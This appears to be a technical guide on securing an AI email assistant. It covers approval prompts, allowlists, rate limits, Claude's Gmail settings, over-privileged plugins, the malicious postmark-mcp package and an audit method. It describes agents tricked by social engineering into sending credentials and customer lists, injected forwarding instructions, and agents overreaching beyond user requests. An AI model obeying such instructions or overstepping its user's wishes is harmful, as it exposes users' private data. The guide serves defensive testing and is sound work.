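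The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than someone protecting their own mailbox. They also judged computer commands, which are harder to assess than emails. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. But these limitations don't easily explain the decline over a session, which is consistent with behaviour outside experiments. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness.

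*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 reports, actions ran without individual approval, sometimes because users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

Standing rules seem to offer an alternative to approving every action, since the user makes each decision once. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had an automated reviewer check actions, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading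 private information.

The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably reduce the total time people spent once Yan included the time for writing the rules.

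The developer should therefore require approval only for actions that can do serious harm, and set firm limits on the rest. If the assistant archives newsletters without asking, the user has more attention left for outgoing messages. The approval prompt should show whether the user can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends. The same study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so the assistant shouldn't start sending replies without asking just because the user approved the last ten.

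### Drafts, allowlists, delays and rate limits

If an assistant can send email, an attacker can misuse it with an ordinary message that contains no hidden text. In tests from June 2026, described in *Phishing for Lobsters*, the data-security company Varonis connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox full of invented business mail. Someone calling himself "Dan", the team lead, wrote from an outside Gmail account and asked for access to a test system during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent him cloud access keys, database passwords and login details for a server. It did so even when strict instructions told it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

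A casual request for a customer list also succeeded under both sets of instructions, and the agent sent out details of 247 companies. The agent was better at spotting technical tricks. It refused to connect a malicious application under either set, and the strict instructions stopped it from using a fake gift-card page. Varonis tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and found both vulnerable to requests that relied on social trust. Varonis doesn't give success rates, so the tests show that such a theft can happen but not how often.

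Five controls could limit this kind of damage, and they protect against different things:

| Control | Effect on a burst of spam | Effect on one message containing secrets | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Nothing leaves until the user sends it. | Stops it if the user notices the problem. | Opening and sending every message |
| Approval of each message | Nothing leaves until the user approves it. | Stops it if the user reads the card. | A decision for every message |
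| Recipient allowlist | Only listed people receive it. | Stops it if the recipient isn't on the list. | Adding new contacts |
| Delayed sending | The user can cancel messages still waiting. | Stops it if the user looks in time. | Later replies |
| Rate limit | Fewer messages leave. | None | Very little |

Drafts and individual approvals both depend on the user's attention. The advantage of a draft is that the user has to open it in the mail program, where editing is as easy as sending, whereas an approval card encourages the user to approve with a single click.

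An allowlist works without the user's attention, but how well it works depends on how addresses get onto it. Considus' plugin allows any address that has appeared as sender or recipient in a message header, and refuses addresses found only in the text or an attachment. This stops an email that says "forward the invoices to this address". It wouldn't have stopped Dan, because his outside address was in the header of his own email. Varonis recommends blocking the first message to any new address or requiring approval for it. The developer should treat an address as known only if the user has personally written to it. If the assistant's own messages counted, one mistaken reply would put the attacker on the list. Even with this rule, an intruder in a colleague's account could still receive the user's mail.

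A rate limit is useful against spam. Suppose the assistant can send 20 messages an hour and the user discovers the problem after two hours. With a rate r and a time to discovery t, the number sent is at most about:

N = r × t = 20 × 2 = 40

Without the cap, thousands of messages might have gone out. The developer should count recipients rather than messages, since one email can go to hundreds of people. The count should also always cover the past 60 minutes. If it restarted on the hour, an attack from 9:30 to 11:30 could send 20 messages in each of three clock hours, or 60 in all.

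The cap on the number of emails sent does almost nothing against theft, because one email can be enough, as it was for Dan. The summariser's read function returns up to 50 messages of 4,000 characters each, so a whole day's mail is at most about 200,000 characters and fits in a single email. Limiting each outgoing message to 2,000 characters would reduce a single leak to 1% of that, but a password would still fit.

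If the assistant sends messages at an even pace, a delay d reduces the number that leave before discovery to r × (t − d). With a ten-minute delay, about 37 of the 40 would already have gone. With a two-hour delay, none would have, but few people want an assistant whose replies take two hours. A short delay helps a user who notices a mistake just after pressing "Send", but it gives little protection when the assistant sends messages overnight.

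For replies, a reasonable combination is individual approval, a list of known contacts and a cap of perhaps 20 recipients an hour. Approval lets the user judge the content of each reply, and the list and cap limit the damage if the user approves everything.

### Claude's Gmail settings

Claude's connection to Gmail combines these controls. In September 2026, Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* reported that Claude asked for consent by default before sending, replying or forwarding. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* added that users could let Claude send without approval, and that Claude could put mail in the trash but not delete it permanently. The second article advised leaving the consent default on.

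Anthropic's current pages confirm most of this, but *Use Google Workspace connectors* says Claude asks before these actions by default "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send mail without asking unless an automated check flags the action or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Someone who followed Engadget's advice to leave the settings alone should therefore check them again. To approve each message, the user can choose Manual mode or set the sending functions to "Always ask" where that option is available. On business plans, the account's owners decide whether members may turn approval off.

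*Gmail*, Anthropic's public listing for the connector, includes functions for drafting, sending, replying, forwarding and moving messages to the trash, but none that permanently deletes a message. It also includes "create_filter". Gmail filters can forward mail, and it's unclear from the listing whether this function can create filters that do so. An organisation that wants only summaries should therefore block it along with the sending functions.

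### When the assistant should act without asking

Approving 20 replies a day would take 11 minutes if the user spent 33 seconds on each card, as people typically did with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, and each card would also interrupt other work. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that constant requests defeat the purpose of an agent. They surveyed 205 people about sharing personal data and trained a system that predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Such a system would be convenient for routine requests, but it would get about three decisions in 20 wrong, which is too many for sending private mail.

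Automated checks can also be safer than a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also reports that teams using Auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the teams that chose it may differ from the rest. But in Yan's study, which used everyday tasks and only 18 actions, asking a person to approve each action blocked at least as much overreach as automated review did. People may do better when they have fewer decisions to make and can understand them.

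Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A request to "clean up", for example, leaves unclear what the agent may destroy. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

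The case for autonomy is therefore strongest for frequent actions that the user can easily reverse, such as archiving newsletters from senders the user has chosen. The user can undo a wrong decision in a few seconds, but if the plugin asked about each newsletter, the user would learn to approve without reading. The case is weaker for trashing messages, because the user may not miss one until the trash has been emptied, and weakest for sending private information to someone new.

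## Checking a plugin before connecting it and after it changes

A developer who connects a ready-made plugin depends on the functions and permissions its author chose. Researchers have surveyed these choices across thousands of plugins and apps. Some counted what the software can do, while others tried to establish whether it needs those abilities, which is harder.

### How many plugins have more authority than they need

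Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP plugins from an online directory. They found commands that use the network in 1,438 plugins (56%), control the computer's system (for instance, by starting other programs) in 1,237 (48%), access files in 613 (24%) and use memory directly in 25 (1%).

These figures show what the plugins can do, but not that any of it is unnecessary. A Gmail plugin with a single read function would count among the 1,438, because it has to contact Gmail. A scan of source code also can't show how often a command runs. The categories can still help a developer examine one plugin, because a mail reader that starts other programs needs an explanation.

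Whether an app needs a permission depends on its job, so *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) compared Microsoft 365 apps with others of the same kind. The researchers found more than 8,000 apps but could obtain a usable description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They sorted these into 24 topics and ran three programs that look for unusual sets of permissions within each topic. All three flagged the same 139 apps (13%). One was a holiday tracker that could change users' mailbox settings.

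An unusual permission isn't always unnecessary. Longo and colleagues examined eight of the flagged apps closely. They count six in their summary as having permissions that were hard to justify, but their case notes clearly describe only four that way. Two others were flagged because they used narrow permissions, limited to one team or chat, that few developers choose. The method also misses excessive permissions that are common within a topic. Two notification apps that could read Teams conversations weren't flagged because many similar apps could too. This is partly why the 13% is much lower than the 81% from the study of Google Workspace apps described earlier, which compared each app with its own task rather than with its peers.

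In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring need. They studied skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. They counted an action as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it or if the task still succeeded without it. Their software picked out suspicious actions, generated requests that would trigger them, and ran the skill with and without each action. A language model then judged the results.

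Of 68,312 usable skills, 8,328 contained a suspicious action and 6,590 (9.6%) failed the full test. One skill was supposed to keep a local record of the user's working sessions. When a user asked for a graph of the past week, its instructions also directed the agent to collect network settings and command history and send data to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram.

People checked 300 of the positive results and, after weighting, confirmed about 94%. The researchers also labelled a separate set of 200 skills by hand, and the software missed five of the 100 over-privileged ones. The requests were artificial, so the 9.6% is a share of skills, not of the tasks people really give them. In 5,541 of the 6,590 skills, at least some of the excess came from the written instructions, so a developer who reviews only a skill's code would miss most of these problems.

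Even a plugin with the right functions can let unauthorised people use them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 MCP plugins running on internet servers (40.55%) let anyone use their functions without logging in. The researchers got 28,715 candidates from two search engines for connected devices and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly to an opening MCP message.

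That percentage doesn't measure excess functions, and a plugin that reports the weather may not need a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 records. A mail plugin that held users' tokens and had no login would be just as dangerous, even if its only function were to read today's inbox.

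### The mail plugin that copied every message

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that a plugin called postmark-mcp was stealing email. Postmark is a service that businesses use to send email from their software. The plugin let a model send messages through Postmark, and developers could download the plugin from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an address the attacker controlled.

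Postmark said it had no connection with the package and had not published a plugin on npm. OSV's public database entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also records that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker, assuming a fifth of the downloads were in use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives 1,643 downloads in total. Neither download count measures how many people sent mail through the harmful version.

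The model did nothing wrong. It asked the plugin to send a message to the right person, and the plugin added the second recipient afterwards. Several of the controls described earlier would therefore have missed the theft:

| Restriction | Would it have stopped the copies? |
|---|---|
| A token that permits only sending | No. The theft needed nothing else. |
| A check on the model's tool calls | No. The calls named only the intended recipient. |
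| User approval of each message | No, if the card showed the model's call. |
| Limiting the plugin's connections to Postmark's servers | No. The copies left through Postmark. |
| A recipient allowlist between the plugin and Postmark | Yes. It would have seen the added address. |
| Staying on version 1.0.15 | Yes, until the developer updated. |
| Reading the changed code before updating | Probably. The change was one line long. |

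A read-only token would have protected a summariser from this line, because the mail provider would have refused to send anything. But a malicious plugin that can read mail can also copy it to the attacker's website with an ordinary web request, which needs no permission from the mail provider. The developer can block that request by running the plugin in an environment that lets it connect only to the provider, while the read-only token blocks copies by email.

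### An audit with a test mailbox

A plugin's documentation isn't enough to show what it can do. Longo and colleagues compared installing the same Wikipedia app from Microsoft Word, Teams and Microsoft's online marketplace, and only Teams showed anything about the app's permissions. The researchers had to install other apps in a test organisation to find out what permissions those apps requested.

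A developer can do the same with a new mail account that contains only invented messages. It should hold at least 60 unread messages from the past day, some older mail, a few attachments and a password-reset email. A second test account can play the part of an outsider. The developer should use the plugin version and settings that users will get, and then carry out these steps:

1. List the functions the plugin offers. Request the list from the running plugin and save every name, description and argument. If the plugin runs on a remote server, try first without logging in. The server should refuse to run any function.
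2. Compare the list with the requirements drawn up at the start. For the daily summariser, only "get_todays_unread_messages" should remain. Read the descriptions too, because they enter the model's input and can contain instructions.
3. Read the scopes the provider has granted. They appear on the account page for connected applications, and often in the response that delivers the token. For a Gmail summariser that reads bodies, the only mailbox scope should be gmail.readonly.
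4. Attempt every forbidden operation with the plugin's own token. Send these requests directly to the mail provider, without using the plugin or the model, and expect a refusal each time.
5. Issue forbidden tool calls directly to the plugin, as if an attacker fully controlled the model. A short script can take the model's place. Try functions the developer has hidden, functions from earlier versions, and the permitted function with extra arguments. If a filtering layer protects the plugin, send the calls through it, and then try to reach the plugin by another route.

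Step 4 can give a false sense of security if the requests contain mistakes. A provider will reject a badly written request to send mail even if the token permits sending. The tester should therefore run each request first with a second token that does permit the operation:

```
for each operation in forbidden_operations:
    result = request(operation, permitted_token)
    require result is "success"              # the request itself is valid
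    restore(test_mailbox)

    before = snapshot(test_mailbox)
    result = request(operation, plugin_token)
    require result is "permission denied"    # a timeout doesn't count
    require snapshot(test_mailbox) equals before
```

The tester should also check that the outside account has received nothing, since an operation can take effect even if the program reports an error.

Steps 4 and 5 test different limits, so they won't always give the same result:

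| Operation | Request to the provider with the plugin's token | Tool call sent directly to the plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Read today's unread inbox | Success | Success |
| Read a message from last year | Success | Refusal, or today's messages only |
| Read a colleague's mailbox | Refusal | Refusal, or today's messages only |
| Draft, send or forward | Refusal | Refusal |
| Label, trash or delete | Refusal | Refusal |
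| Create a forwarding rule | Refusal | Refusal |
| Fetch a web page | Not a mail operation | Refusal |

The result in the second row isn't a fault in the plugin, because only the plugin's code can enforce the one-day limit. The tester should still record the result so the developer can decide whether to add an intermediary.

### Why the test should assume a compromised model

If a tester emails the summariser an instruction such as "forward this inbox to me" and no message arrives, the plugin may have blocked the call, or the model may have ignored the instruction and never made one. Many testers would start with this test, but if the model made no call, the result doesn't show whether the plugin would have blocked it. A better-worded email might still succeed.

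In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) used the AgentDojo benchmark to test a program that checks an agent's tool calls. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the call that the attacker wanted, so the tests didn't depend on whether the model would have made that call. Muruaga ran 609 combinations of task and attack, with and without the checking program.

Without the program, attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of task. With it, none did. Attacks that destroyed something fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and attacks that altered something, such as a calendar, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. (Some attacks failed even without protection because they depended on information the agent had not yet fetched.)

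The 18 attacks that still succeeded show how this kind of test can expose weaknesses in the rules. In 14 of them, the attacker's call was of the same general type as one the user's task required, so the rules couldn't separate the two. The other four deleted a file because Muruaga's rules didn't forbid deletion after reading. Nobody would have found that missing rule if the model had refused the attacks. On another benchmark, Muruaga deliberately removed a single rule, and the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

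The evaluation doesn't cover everything a compromised model could do. It inserts the attack at one fixed point, while a real attacker might spread it over many steps or adjust it after each refusal. Muruaga also designed the program and its rules, and used only simulated services. In a separate set of attacks, an agent that read private data in one session could send it out in the next, because the program kept no record across sessions. Anyone testing an assistant with memory should therefore split some attacks across two sessions.

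A read-only summariser is easier to test than Muruaga's agents because it never has a legitimate reason to send or delete email. Its plugin therefore doesn't have to distinguish good requests to do so from bad ones.

### How many test attacks are enough

Suppose a tester sends 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. On the earlier assumption that attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that none of n attempts succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

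p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 300, this gives 0.99%. The tester can therefore rule out a success rate of 1% at that confidence level, but not 0.9%. The last column of the table shows what an attacker could achieve with 100 emails at the highest plausible rate.

| Test attacks, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate per email | Chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds at that rate |
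|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A summariser could therefore pass all 300 tests even though an attacker could probably defeat it in an afternoon. Attack success rates in this range are realistic. Muruaga cites results from the Gray Swan IPI Arena, in which some attacks succeeded against each of 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. At 0.5%, a tester who sent 100 attack emails would see none succeed about 61% of the time.

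The calculation also assumes that the attacker's emails resemble the tester's. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that tests with a fixed set of attacks often greatly overestimate a defence's effectiveness, because an attacker can keep rewriting an email until it works.

A deterministic refusal needs only one test for each forbidden operation in each configuration, because the same call always gets the same answer. Ten forbidden operations and separate configurations for Gmail and Outlook require 20 tool calls, which a script can finish in minutes.

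A plugin's configuration includes its version, settings and scopes, so the tester should run the checks again when any of these changes. If the result of a check depends on a function's arguments, the tester should also repeat it with different values. For example, if a function lets the model choose a start time and a number of messages, the tester should try values just inside and just outside each limit, as well as missing and nonsensical ones.

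No permission prevents a false or incomplete summary, so the tester still has to send the summariser hostile emails and measure how often one changes the entry for another message or adds a fake warning. The sample-size table applies to those results.

### Measuring whether the summariser still works

A plugin that refuses every call would pass all the security tests. The developer should therefore also measure two rates on ordinary mail:

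completion rate = complete summaries ÷ summaries attempted

false refusal rate = legitimate calls refused ÷ legitimate calls made

A summary is complete if it accounts for every message that arrived in the period, including those that appear only as a count. The test mornings should include an empty inbox, one with more than 50 messages, an email without text and a temporary error from the provider.

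The developer should also run an unrestricted version on the same invented mail, because models can fail for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. In Muruaga's tests of usefulness, which covered 949 combinations of task and attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a completion rate of only 68.8% on banking tasks without restrictions. On office tasks, its rate was 96.2% without restrictions, 86.7% when simulated users approved the actions that needed approval, and 81.5% when the program refused those actions. Over all 949 combinations, the restrictions lowered the rate by 8.6 percentage points with approval and 13.9 without it. On travel tasks, the rate did not fall when approval was available.

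The daily summariser's completion rate should fall much less, because it makes only one kind of call, which its plugin always allows. If the rate does fall, the more likely cause is the filter that removes login codes and account-security messages. For example, a rule that drops every email containing the word "password" would also drop a colleague's question about the office printer's password.

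### Checking again after every update

The audit covers one version of a plugin. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists a plugin that changes its behaviour after an audit as a separate threat, called a "rug pull". Its remedies include cryptographic signatures and packages identified by a fingerprint of their contents. A signature shows who published a file, so it wouldn't have helped against postmark-mcp, whose publisher could have signed the harmful version too. A fingerprint lets the developer check that the file is the one they tested.

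The developer should pin the plugin and the other packages it uses, which means fixing the exact version and fingerprint of each so that the software never installs a newer one automatically. However, a pinned plugin also misses security fixes, such as those for the Kubernetes and Neo4j plugins described earlier. A sensible compromise is to install security fixes as soon as they pass the audit and delay routine updates by two weeks. ThaiCERT dates the harmful version of postmark-mcp to 17 September 2025, and OSV published its warning on 26 September, so a two-week delay would have been long enough for the warning to appear before the update was installed.

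At each update, a script can compare the new list of functions, descriptions, arguments and scopes with the saved one. New functions should stay off, and a request for a new scope should stop the update until someone approves it. This comparison wouldn't have caught postmark-mcp, because according to Koi the only change was one added line of code, so someone should also read the changed code. If the plugin can send mail, the tester should use it to send a message from the test account and check every recipient in the mail service's own records.

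The developer can't pin a plugin that runs on another company's server, because its operator can change the code at any time without changing the address or the list of functions. The developer can repeat the comparison every day and run the direct tool calls on a schedule, but can't inspect the code. This is a good reason to prefer a plugin that runs on the developer's own server for a program that reads private mail.

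Logs help find what the audit missed. For each call, ordinary code outside the model should record the time, the function, the arguments, the plugin's version and whether the call succeeded. It shouldn't record message bodies or tokens, since the log would then be another copy of the mailbox. An attempt to call "send message" is worth an alert even when the plugin refuses it, because it may mean that a hostile email has reached the model. A malicious plugin can omit entries from its own log, so the developer should compare that log with the provider's records where possible. After the postmark-mcp theft, both Koi and Postmark told users to check their email logs.

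Removing a plugin requires deleting the installed copy and withdrawing its access to the mail account. The postmark-mcp package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its developer, but copies already on users' computers kept working. Any token the plugin had obtained may remain valid even after a user deletes the copy, so the user or administrator has to withdraw the grant in the mail account's settings. The developer should also delete the stored credentials. A review every three months would catch grants left over from trials, some of which might otherwise never expire.

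### Acceptance checklist

The checklist is for a daily summariser that reads message bodies and has no other functions. The developer should not connect the plugin until it meets every condition.

| Check | Condition for accepting the plugin | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The mail provider, the developer's own team or another publisher whose identity the developer has confirmed | When the publisher changes |
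| Version | An exact version and fingerprint, with automatic updates off | Every update |
| Code and instructions | Someone has read them, or the changes since the last accepted version | Every update |
| Login | A remote plugin runs nothing for a visitor without credentials | Every update, and monthly |
| Functions | One read function, with no free choice of account, folder or date | Every update; daily for a remote plugin |
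| Scopes | gmail.readonly or Mail.Read, and no other mailbox permission | Every update |
| Reach | One user's mailbox for each token | Every update |
| Token test | The provider refuses to draft, send, label, trash, delete or add a rule | Every change of scope |
| Direct tool calls | The plugin refuses every forbidden call, including hidden functions and extra arguments | Every update or change of settings |
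| Network | The plugin can connect only to the mail provider | Every change of server |
| Display | Plain text, with no images or links from the model | Every change to the application |
| Hostile emails | The number of tests, the number of distorted summaries and the highest plausible rate are on record, and the developer accepts that rate | Every change of model |
| Usefulness | The completion rate is close to that of an unrestricted version, and the plugin refuses no legitimate calls | Every update or change of model |
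| Logs | Calls and refusals appear in a log that the model can't change, without message bodies or tokens | Monthly |
| Removal | A named person knows how to withdraw the grant and has tried it on the test account | Every three months |
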